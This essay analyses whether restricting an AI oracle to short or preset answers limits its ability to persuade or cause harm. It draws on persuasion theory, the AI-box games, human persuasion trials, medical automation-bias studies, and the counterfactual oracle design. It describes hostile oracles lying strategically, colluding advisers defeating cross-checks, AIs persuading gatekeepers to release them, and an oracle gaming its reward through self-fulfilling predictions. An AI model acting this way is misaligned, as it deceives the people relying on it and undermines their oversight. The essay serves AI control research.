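They solve in full a class of problems in which the receiver has a safe default and takes a risky action only when sure enough that it is the right one. Suppose a foundation is considering ten projects, exactly one of which is the best, and all ten are equally likely to be it. The foundation funds a project only if it is at least 50% sure that this is the best one, and otherwise keeps its money. An AI wants the money spent and doesn't care on what. Their solution gives these results:

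| Permitted answers | Bits per answer | How often the AI gets a project funded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 100% |

With two answers, the AI can use one to recommend project A. It gives that answer whenever A is the best project, and equally often when it isn't, so the foundation is just sure enough to pay. The other answer leads to no funding. With five answers, the AI can recommend a different project with each, and the foundation is always sure enough to pay. Short lists therefore help, since a one-bit limit gives the AI only a fifth of what it wants. But the benefit disappears once the list has five answers, far fewer than anyone would need to choose among a million research projects.

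A limit on total bits restrains an AI persuader even less if it can answer many questions together. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) describes a firm with many projects, half of them good. Investors gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least seven-eighths sure it is good. With one yes/no message per project, the firm can get about 57% (4/7) of its projects approved.

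Then the investors allow the firm only half as many messages as projects. If the firm uses its messages on half the projects and ignores the rest, approvals fall to about 29%. If it instead pairs the projects and sends one message per pair, it can raise approvals to a third of all projects. It does this by always recommending a pair when both projects are good, never when both are bad, and one time in six when just one is good. The firm can get close to 52% by grouping projects into larger and larger batches, so halving the number of bits reduces its approvals by only about a tenth.

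Le Treust and Tomala took batching from Shannon's coding methods but had to model the receiver differently. Information theory usually assumes a receiver who decodes a message and takes it at face value, whereas the investors in their model ask why the firm sent it. Batching also requires a sender that cares about the whole batch. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule that an oracle's reward must end with each question would, if it worked, give the oracle no reason to do so.

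### When the reader can ignore the sender

The prosecutor's success depends on the law that requires an honest report. Without that law, the prosecutor would say "guilty" about everyone. The judge would realise this, learn nothing from the word, and go back to acquitting everyone.

Economists call this situation cheap talk, meaning that the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, points out that a cheap-talk game always has an outcome in which the receiver ignores the sender. If the two have directly opposed interests, or if the sender always wants the same one of two actions, no other outcome is better for the sender. A reader who knows that an oracle is hostile in this way is completely safe from its answers, however long they are, but gets no use from them, as with Lampson's total isolation.

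Most conflicts of interest are partial. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose an AI knows how much computing power a project needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Its operators want to supply exactly that amount, but the AI always wants 0.1 more. If the operators believed exact figures, the AI would exaggerate, so exact figures aren't credible.

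The AI can credibly report whether the need is "low" or "high", with the line drawn at 0.3. Operators then supply the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the true need is 0.3, the AI would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. With a bias of 0.1, no finer division is credible, so the conflict of interest limits the AI to one useful bit, however much data the channel can carry. With a bias of 0.01, the AI could credibly distinguish seven ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it could say nothing useful.

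So a known conflict of interest limits what a careful reader will take from an answer, and a cap on length may add no further limit. A sender with a known bias can still sometimes convey useful information, though. In an example that Wolitzky takes from later work, a seller with two goods wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. The buyer can't trust the seller's praise but can trust a statement about which good is better, and hearing it raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, which benefits both of them. Similarly, a reader might be able to trust an oracle that wanted some project funded to say which project is better, although even a slight preference between the projects could make that answer unreliable.

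The two theories fit together, because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender who can commit to a rule gains at least as much as in any other form of communication. So 60% is the most any prosecutor can achieve when the judge understands what the prosecutor is doing. In laboratory experiments by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, described in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, people responded to commitment broadly as the theory predicts, though not all of them did.

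### Which model fits an oracle AI

An oracle has something like the prosecutor's commitment. Developers can ask it thousands of questions whose answers they know, and can run the same copy again. Kamenica and Gentzkow list reputation and publicly observable tests among the things that make commitment realistic, and a tested AI has more of both than a stranger does. But no law makes it report honestly, and the tests show only how it answers questions that people could check. If an AI decides afresh each time what to say, considering the consequences, its answers are closer to cheap talk.

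Pure cheap talk with a known enemy doesn't fit well either, because people who were sure an AI was hostile would have little reason to ask it anything. More realistically, they think it is probably honest but aren't certain. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies this middle case. Its example is a central bank that usually issues its official report but sometimes, under pressure, releases whatever message the country's leader wants. The firm reading the report can't tell which has happened.

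The reactor shows what this means for an oracle. Suppose the reactor is safe on 90% of days and the engineers start it only if they are 99% sure. The AI is either honest or hostile, and a hostile one always says "safe". If x is the probability that it is honest, then after hearing "safe" the engineers should believe that the reactor is safe with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)).

This reaches 99% when x is about 91%. Engineers who are more than about 91% sure that the AI is honest will start the reactor on its word, and their reasoning will be correct.

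If an accident costs $1 billion, requiring 99% confidence that a start is safe makes sense when each safe start is worth about $10 million. An honest AI then earns the engineers about $9 million a day on average, and a hostile one costs them about $91 million. If they are 91% sure the AI is honest, the expected gain and loss balance, so taking its advice is on average no worse than ignoring it, just as it was for the judge. But they have only one AI, and if it is hostile, they will start the reactor on every unsafe day until there is an accident.

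This model explains why both sides of the argument about bits can sound right. One side pictures a suspicious reader, who gives a "yes" no weight, while the other pictures a trusting reader, who starts a reactor because of it. The answer is the same length in both cases, but x is different. A low-bandwidth oracle could even make matters worse if its users trusted its answers because it had few to choose from.

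The engineers have better ways to protect themselves than shortening the answer. They can demand more certainty before acting, look for evidence that doesn't come from the AI, or ask a second adviser with different interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses the last option, modelling misaligned AI advisers as senders who commit to a rule, like the prosecutor. It assumes roughly that some weighted mixture of the advisers' aims matches the user's, even if no single adviser's aims do, so the advisers are biased in different directions.

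Wolitzky points out that if every adviser dislikes some action, the receiver can threaten to take it whenever their reports differ. Each adviser then does best by telling the truth if the others do. In the reactor example, the action might be leaving the reactor off and replacing both AIs. The threat doesn't work against advisers that coordinate on the same lie, and two copies of one model, with the same aims and similar habits, would be well placed to do that without communicating.

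## How much an AI can persuade in few words

Shannon left meaning out of his theory of communication because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem of reproducing at one end of a line a message selected at the other. As Warren Weaver wrote in the introduction to Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a message loaded with meaning and pure nonsense can be exactly equal as information. At eight bits per character, "safe" and "soap" are both 32 bits long, but engineers who asked about a reactor's condition would start it only if the answer was "safe".

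Weaver (1949) divided the problems of communication into three levels: technical (whether the symbols arrive intact), semantic (whether they convey the intended meaning) and influential (whether they change what the receiver does). Channel capacity belongs to the technical level and persuasion to the influential level. Limiting the bits an AI can output therefore makes it less persuasive only to the extent that persuading people takes many words. Theorems about channels cannot determine how many words it takes, because that depends on how people respond to messages.

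### The AI-box games

People who think an AI could persuade its guards to release it often mention a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that later became MIRI, devised in 2002. One player acts as an AI in a sealed computer, and the other acts as a gatekeeper who has resolved to keep it there. They chat privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI's player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI for $10 that March and for $20 that July, and was released both times.

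*Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which Yudkowsky played after people began offering thousands of dollars to see it done. He won the first and lost the next two, so his full record is three wins in five games.

Five games with the same person playing the AI would be weak evidence even if the transcripts were public. The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome, because Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read a transcript and tell themselves that they would have held out. As a result, nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on anyone else. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Yampolskiy, in *Leakproofing the singularity*, called the games unscientific and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible.

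The written rules partly support Yampolskiy's complaint. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, can't consult friends or a committee, and must accept the account of any test given by the AI's player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can declare that the AI has supplied one. Other rules favour the gatekeeper, since the AI's player can't offer real money or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase.

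Two hours of chat can run to thousands of words, so the games provide almost no evidence about short answers. Yudkowsky later suggested a harder version in which the gatekeeper has promised to destroy the AI immediately and the AI has time for a single sentence. *AI box*, an online discussion of this version, collected readers' suggestions for the sentence but did not test them on a gatekeeper.

### What persuaders lose by being brief

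Large randomised trials provide much better evidence, although they test political opinions more often than decisions about dangerous machines. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for about nine minutes on average.

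Some participants read a single 200-word message and could not reply, so the model had no chance to answer their objections. Conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than the message for one model and 3.6 points (52%) for another. This implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as conversation did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) restricted length more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AIs or human persuaders, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AIs were more persuasive than these debaters, even though the debaters could choose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and competed for prizes of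 up to £1,000.

To close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also made some of the AIs write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters had.

| Persuader | Words per message | Factual claims per conversation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
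| Debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | about 5 | 10 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | about 12 | 10 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | about 37 | 14 |

The restriction removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. This is good evidence that brevity makes an AI less persuasive, but shortening the AI's messages by about four-fifths reduced its effect by only about three-tenths.

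Conversations lasted a little over six exchanges in both conditions, so the restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the unrestricted one about 1,900. At 48 bits per word, the restricted AI used roughly 17,000 bits to achieve ten points of persuasion, and the unrestricted one used 92,000 to achieve fourteen. The restricted AI was therefore nearly four times as persuasive per bit. The trial doesn't show how much of the loss in persuasion was due to length alone, because the restricted AI also waited about a minute and a half before each reply, while the unrestricted one replied in under a second. People may argue back more in their heads when they have time to think.

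Both trials suggest that much of an AI's persuasive effect comes from facts, or what look like facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that telling a model to supply information worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. In the later trial, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect across 13 groups of persuaders. If persuasion depends on making many claims, a word limit should restrain it, because claims take words to state.

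However, the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and the number doesn't explain everything, since the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested the effect of length more cleanly by varying the maximum length of an argument, but its persuaders and readers were all language models. Longer arguments generally worked better, especially on questions with a correct answer, though the benefit could weaken when they were very long.

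Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections months away, but much less so about an AI that needs a gatekeeper to make only one decision. If the gatekeeper releases it on the day of the conversation, changing their mind later may not help.

Talking to an AI can also change what people do. In one experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Releasing a dangerous machine is a much bigger decision than giving up a pound, and nobody has run a trial with stakes that high.

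### Can knowledge of the reader replace words?

A program can report an illness to an insurer in one bit if the insurer already knows what to look for. Personal data might help a persuader in a similar way. An AI that knew what someone cared about could make only the one argument that would move them.

The evidence that an AI can persuade in few words is mixed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had people hold short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Without personal information about its opponent, GPT-4 was slightly more persuasive than the human debaters, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). Its advantage was larger when it had that information.

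Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested personalisation on a much larger scale and found that it added only 0.43 points on average. They told the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained some models on details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. So personal data has not yet proved a powerful substitute for argument. These trials let the persuaders write at length, though, and tailoring could matter more when an AI has only one line.

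Confidence is another possible substitute, because it takes very few words to express. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a setting that is closer to a two-answer oracle than a political debate is. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-answer questions, with a reward for correct answers. Most chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

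People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. The score fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so with five times as many words, Claude lowered the score roughly twice as much. The humans' 14 short words come to about 540 bits, which is far more than one bit but much less than a detailed argument takes.

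Liu and colleagues estimated that word count accounted for the largest part of Claude's advantage, but the estimate was so imprecise that the effect could have been due to chance once they controlled for other features of the writing. Extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" had a smaller estimated effect, but a statistically reliable one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the same pattern, but found that their AIs used fewer extreme words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

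Trust in Claude also declined during the quiz. At first, people followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than the human persuaders' advice, but that lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline was steepest after people had seen through a bad argument. After staying at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people followed its later advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. A hostile oracle would therefore do better to answer honestly until a lie was worth telling, and to lie about something its readers couldn't judge for themselves.

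### A sentence or less

Some everyday AI outputs are much shorter than a debate, such as the next few words an autocomplete tool suggests as someone types. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant was secretly biased were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

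*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell Tech, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, people moved about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 towards the AI's position, even when they didn't accept the suggested text. Warnings didn't prevent this. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people partly persuade themselves when they write the biased view in their own essay.

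This suggests that a small prompt can draw on the reader's own effort. It doesn't show that a few words are enough, because the tool kept making suggestions for as long as people wrote. The suggestions also may not have been very short. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Naaman says autocomplete was limited to short completions three years earlier but now offers to write entire emails.

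Voice assistants give a single spoken answer. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested biased answers on 1,736 Americans, using an Australian election the participants knew almost nothing about. Asking a simulated Alexa one question and hearing one biased reply shifted voting preferences by more than 40%. Several replies biased the same way shifted them by more than 65%. Related experiments used written answer boxes with text as blunt as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", which takes about 300 bits.

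These are large effects for so little text, but the participants had no stake in the election and only short biographies to go on. An answer can easily sway someone who has almost no opinion. The same answer would presumably have less effect on an Australian who had followed the campaign.

The effect of a short text also depends on where people see it, even when its length stays the same. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries placed above the search results changed people's attitudes more than summaries placed halfway down the page.

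A quiz that matches voters to candidates can influence them with even fewer words, because it only has to name one candidate. Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, gave such a quiz to 773 undecided American voters, ignored their answers, and recommended a candidate chosen in advance. Support for that candidate rose by between 51% and 95%. If 50 in every 100 voters had favoured the candidate beforehand, between about 75 and 98 would have afterwards. No participant showed any sign of realising that the quiz had manipulated them, presumably because they thought the recommendation came from their own answers.

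An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest to testing how much a single bit from an AI can persuade. People looked at 12 faces and decided whether the group was more sad or more happy. Then they saw which of the two answers an AI had given and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed.

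The AI gave no reasons, so the change can't have come from argument. The researchers had told participants that the AI was trained for the task, which gave them grounds to trust it. The faces were also hard to judge, and nothing important depended on the answer. People deciding whether to start a reactor should be harder to persuade, unless they have asked the AI because they can't judge the question themselves.

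### Persuasion per bit

Nobody has measured persuasion per bit. Researchers would need to have an AI try to influence the same decision with messages of different lengths, from one word upwards, while keeping its speed, its readers and their trust in it the same. Changing only the length is hard. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking a model for a different persuasive style also changes how much it writes, and that forcing it to write less can make it less persuasive.

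Results from one setting may not carry over to another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Most of the variation between studies came from the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject.

Shannon's capacity holds for every sender, whereas even a reliable curve of persuasion against length would show only what the persuaders in the trial achieved. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A curve drawn from the weaker version would have underestimated how persuasive the stronger one could be.

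The trials also report averages, but a gatekeeper is one person who either gives way or doesn't. An average shift of 14 points can include many people who changed sides. Among those who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the unrestricted AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The design for a low-bandwidth oracle relies on K, the length of the shortest dangerous message. The trials don't measure K, because it depends on the most easily persuaded reader and the message that would sway them most.

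The evidence does support the weaker claim that limiting an AI to short paragraphs instead of essays makes it somewhat less persuasive. Limiting it to a few words probably reduces its persuasiveness further, but the reduction is unlikely to be proportional to the cut in length.

### When people write the answers

Defenders of short answer lists can accept all of this and still have a good reply. *AI box question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting people ask anything but limiting the AI to responses such as "Yes", "No", "Maybe" or "The first option". If people write the list before the AI sees the question, the AI composes no words.

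Limiting an AI to that list removes nearly everything that made the AIs in these trials persuasive. It can't make a single factual claim, let alone 37. It can't answer an objection, flatter its reader, tell a moving story, make a threat or adjust its tone to someone's personality. A list of this kind would also have blocked whatever Yudkowsky typed during those two-hour games.

The reply is therefore much stronger than the claim that short messages are harmless. A 20-character limit would still let an AI write "yoursonisindanger". A human-written list of allowed messages wouldn't, although it also allows only short messages.

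The choice itself can still influence people. The AI that judged the faces only picked one of two answers, and the matching quiz only named a candidate. Neither needed to make an argument, because people already trusted the source. An AI limited to a list can use whatever trust its readers have in it to steer them towards the wrong option.

The people who write the list of permitted answers can also give the AI an argument by accident. Suppose one answer is "Safe to start, and every hour of delay puts hospital patients at risk". Engineers may have written it for a real emergency, but a hostile AI could choose it when there is none. Plain labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" leave the AI less able to persuade. Position also affects persuasion, so the designers, not the AI, should decide how the answers appear on the screen.

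An AI restricted to a list of permitted answers can still compose its own messages if the list is long enough. If the list is 1,000 common words, one answer conveys very little, but twenty in a row can form a sentence, which takes only about 200 bits. A series of 200 yes-or-no answers carries the same number of bits, but a reader who doesn't know a code can't get a message from it. The protection comes from permitting only answers that people can't read together as a new message, and counting bits doesn't measure that.

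## How a short answer can do harm by being acted on

Plain labels such as "yes" and "no" give an AI almost no way to persuade anyone, but people who ask a question usually intend to act on the reply. Suppose a canteen asks an AI whether to approve a lunch order, and a hospital asks it whether to give a patient a drug. Each reply is one bit, but a wrong "yes" would only leave the canteen with unwanted sandwiches, while at the hospital it may kill the patient. The doctor doesn't have to believe anything unusual for this to happen, because the hospital asked the AI in order to decide.

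### The decision sets the price

The expected harm of a wrong answer is

H = f × (L₁ − L₀),

where f is the chance that people follow the answer when they would otherwise have decided differently, L₁ is the loss if they follow it, and L₀ is the loss if they don't. The length of the answer is not in the formula. It can affect f, because an essay may win over people who would ignore a bare label, but both losses depend on the decision.

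*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives numbers for all three terms from an experiment on 105 physicians. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each result immediately.

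They gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients with the favourable label and 55.7% of those with the unfavourable one. Switching a patient's label therefore changed the treatment in about 34% of cases, so f is 0.336. Going without the drug raised the chance of staying ill from 30% to 80%, so

H = 0.336 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.168,

or about 17 lost recoveries for every 100 patients with the wrong label.

A short list of permitted answers makes the potential harm easier to estimate. With two answers, the designers can write down what people will do after each one and how bad that would be if the answer were wrong. They can't do this for an AI that writes essays or picks among a million research projects. But they still have to examine the decisions people will make, because even a very short list can include an answer that leads to a terrible one.

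### How often people follow a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Recent trials, mostly in medicine, give a very wide range for f.

Some of that range comes from how researchers count, because people who agree with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without an AI. The AI displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. Counting every match gives a follow rate of 78%, but in 81 of those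 93 readings the pathologist had also got the case wrong without the AI, so the AI's mistake accounted for only 12.

Twelve is still a substantial number, because the AI could only mislead pathologists who would otherwise have been right. The trial's figures imply that at most 39 of the 120 readings would have been right, so the wrong display changed at least three in ten of those. Over the whole trial the AI did far more good than harm, since 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right, but a hostile AI would have made errors more often.

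The largest effects come from a study that first gave radiologists reason to trust the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. Naming a category on the scale they used takes less than three bits. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

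Even physicians trained to question AI can be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Bihorac (2026) describes one of these errors in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. The patient had the drooping eyelids and antibodies of myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested the fatal nerve disease ALS and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never received.

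Physicians given sound advice named the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose advice had planted errors in three of the six cases. The 76.1% covers all six cases, so the drop in the three with errors was presumably larger. Bihorac points out that the trial can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

ChatGPT's recommendations were more than bare labels, but an experiment with 101 American radiologists suggests that an answer's length matters less than its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave some of the radiologists a single diagnosis in about 60 words, others a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and others one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The list and the step-by-step answer were each around 200 words long.

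When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases after the short output, 30% after the reasoning, and 63% to 80% after the list. The reasoning and the list were both three times as long as the short output, but only the list increased agreement. These percentages come from few cases, and the AI didn't make the same mistakes in each format, so the exact gaps may differ elsewhere.

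### What makes people follow less

The most popular remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers, who chose a plan and a reason for it in classroom scenarios. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who had recorded their own judgement first had 60% lower odds of copying it completely. They did slightly worse when the advice was good, but this could have been chance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* similarly reports that physicians deferred to an AI more when its suggestion came before their own judgement.

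The harm done by one-bit advice can depend on how it is presented. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time answered "match" or "mismatch". In one condition, people saw its answer with the photographs; in another, they decided first and saw its answer only if it contradicted theirs. People accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions in the first condition and 0.9% in the second.

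However, in another 1.92% of decisions, people made the same mistake as the AI on their own. Because they agreed with the AI, nothing prompted them to look again. Including these cases, they ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer in 2.82% of decisions, more often than when they had seen its answer from the start. Deciding first protects people only from AI errors they wouldn't make themselves.

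Warnings help too, but only partly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers classified tissue samples as positive or negative with help from a biased AI. People who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its errors less than people who learned that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and biases also reduced the influence of the AI's bias. But even after a warning, people with the AI's help made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

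Hiding doubtful answers seems safer than warning about them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested hiding them in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians treating patients who were short of breath. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of three possible causes. On the cases where its scores were misleading, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the AI and 50% with it. When the screen hid the misleading scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you", they were right 55% of the time.

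Hiding the scores changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Clinicians working alone failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time, and this rose to 42% when the AI deferred to them. They had ticked a box to confirm that a missing score gave no information about the patient, but many seem to have read it as a "no" anyway. An oracle that may answer "yes", "no" or not at all therefore has three possible outputs, and people may act on any of them.

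Doctors' working conditions and the law matter as well. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but seemed to make it more damaging. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, which may discourage them from doing so. A hospital could cap its AI at one bit per patient and still have a high f because its doctors feared malpractice suits.

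### When an answer makes itself true

The physicians who treated Vinas and colleagues' fictitious patients had 60 chances to notice that the labels were meaningless, but most didn't. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients with the favourable label and 51 for the others, when the correct figure was 50 for both. They also rated the AI fairly reliable, at 3.65 out of 5.

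The physicians' own decisions helped to mislead them. At the rates they gave the drug, about 65% of patients with the favourable label would recover, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who compared only recovery rates would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well. The label was a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true at least in part because people act on it.

An oracle rewarded for accuracy could exploit the fact that people act on its answers, without any wish to harm or escape. Suppose it predicts whether each patient will recover, and physicians give a drug only to those it predicts will recover. Of the patients who get the drug, 70% recover, compared with 20% of those who don't, so the oracle is right 70% of the time when it predicts recovery and 80% of the time when it predicts no recovery. It therefore earns the most by predicting that nobody will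 recover, which reduces recoveries from 70 in 100 to 20. Each answer is only one bit, and the oracle is more accurate than an honest one would be.

Whether the oracle benefits from giving the harmful answer depends on how far physicians trust it. In the experiment, physicians still treated 56% of patients with an unfavourable forecast, and at that rate the oracle would be right more often by predicting recovery. If physicians kept treating 89% of patients with a favourable forecast, the harmful answer would become the more accurate one once they withheld the drug from about 70% of patients with an unfavourable forecast. The oracle's incentive to mislead physicians would therefore grow as they followed its forecasts more closely.

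Armstrong and O'Rourke saw this difficulty in their low-bandwidth oracle, whose answer people always read. They recommend asking it only questions that are "top answer preserving", which they define as

argmax E(R(o′) | silence) = argmax E(R(o′)).

Here R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, E is the expected value, and argmax picks the permitted answer that scores best. The left side assumes that the oracle gives no answer. The condition requires the best answer to be the same whether or not the oracle answers. The recovery question fails this test. If the oracle gave no answer, physicians would treat everyone, and "will recover" would be the better prediction. Once physicians act on its answers, "won't recover" becomes the better prediction.

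A prediction can change events and still be scored as correct. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for naming the share that will rise most next week, and that shares A, B and C would rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if it said nothing. If naming a share adds one percentage point to its rise, A rises most whichever share the oracle names, so A is the only answer that earns the full reward. If naming a share adds three points, naming B would make it rise by 6% and overtake A. The oracle can then earn the full reward by naming either A or B, and the reward no longer determines which it chooses. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions the worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because it is then determining the outcome more than describing it.

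To apply the condition, people have to know how they and everyone else would react to each answer. That is feasible for a question about the factors of a number but hard for one about a stock market. *Contest* accepts that a low-bandwidth oracle's answer is a self-confirming prediction and relies on the small number of possible answers to limit the damage, but in the hospital case two possible answers were enough to cause harm.

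### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, changes the AI's incentives. People ask it to predict a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit. It writes down an answer, and what happens next depends on a random event called an erasure.

Usually there is no erasure. The oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. On the rare occasions when there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits until the true value of F is known and scores the hidden answer. The reward is

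R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that pays best on average for stating the true expected value. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is an example.

The oracle gains nothing from influencing its readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads its prediction. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. In the hospital, physicians who see no prediction treat everyone, so the oracle would put the chance of recovery at 70%.

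Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6, with a published prediction of 6, would actually make

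0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A small neural network was trained only on cases where the prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It still made errors when its predictions were published, because it was forecasting what would happen if nobody read them.

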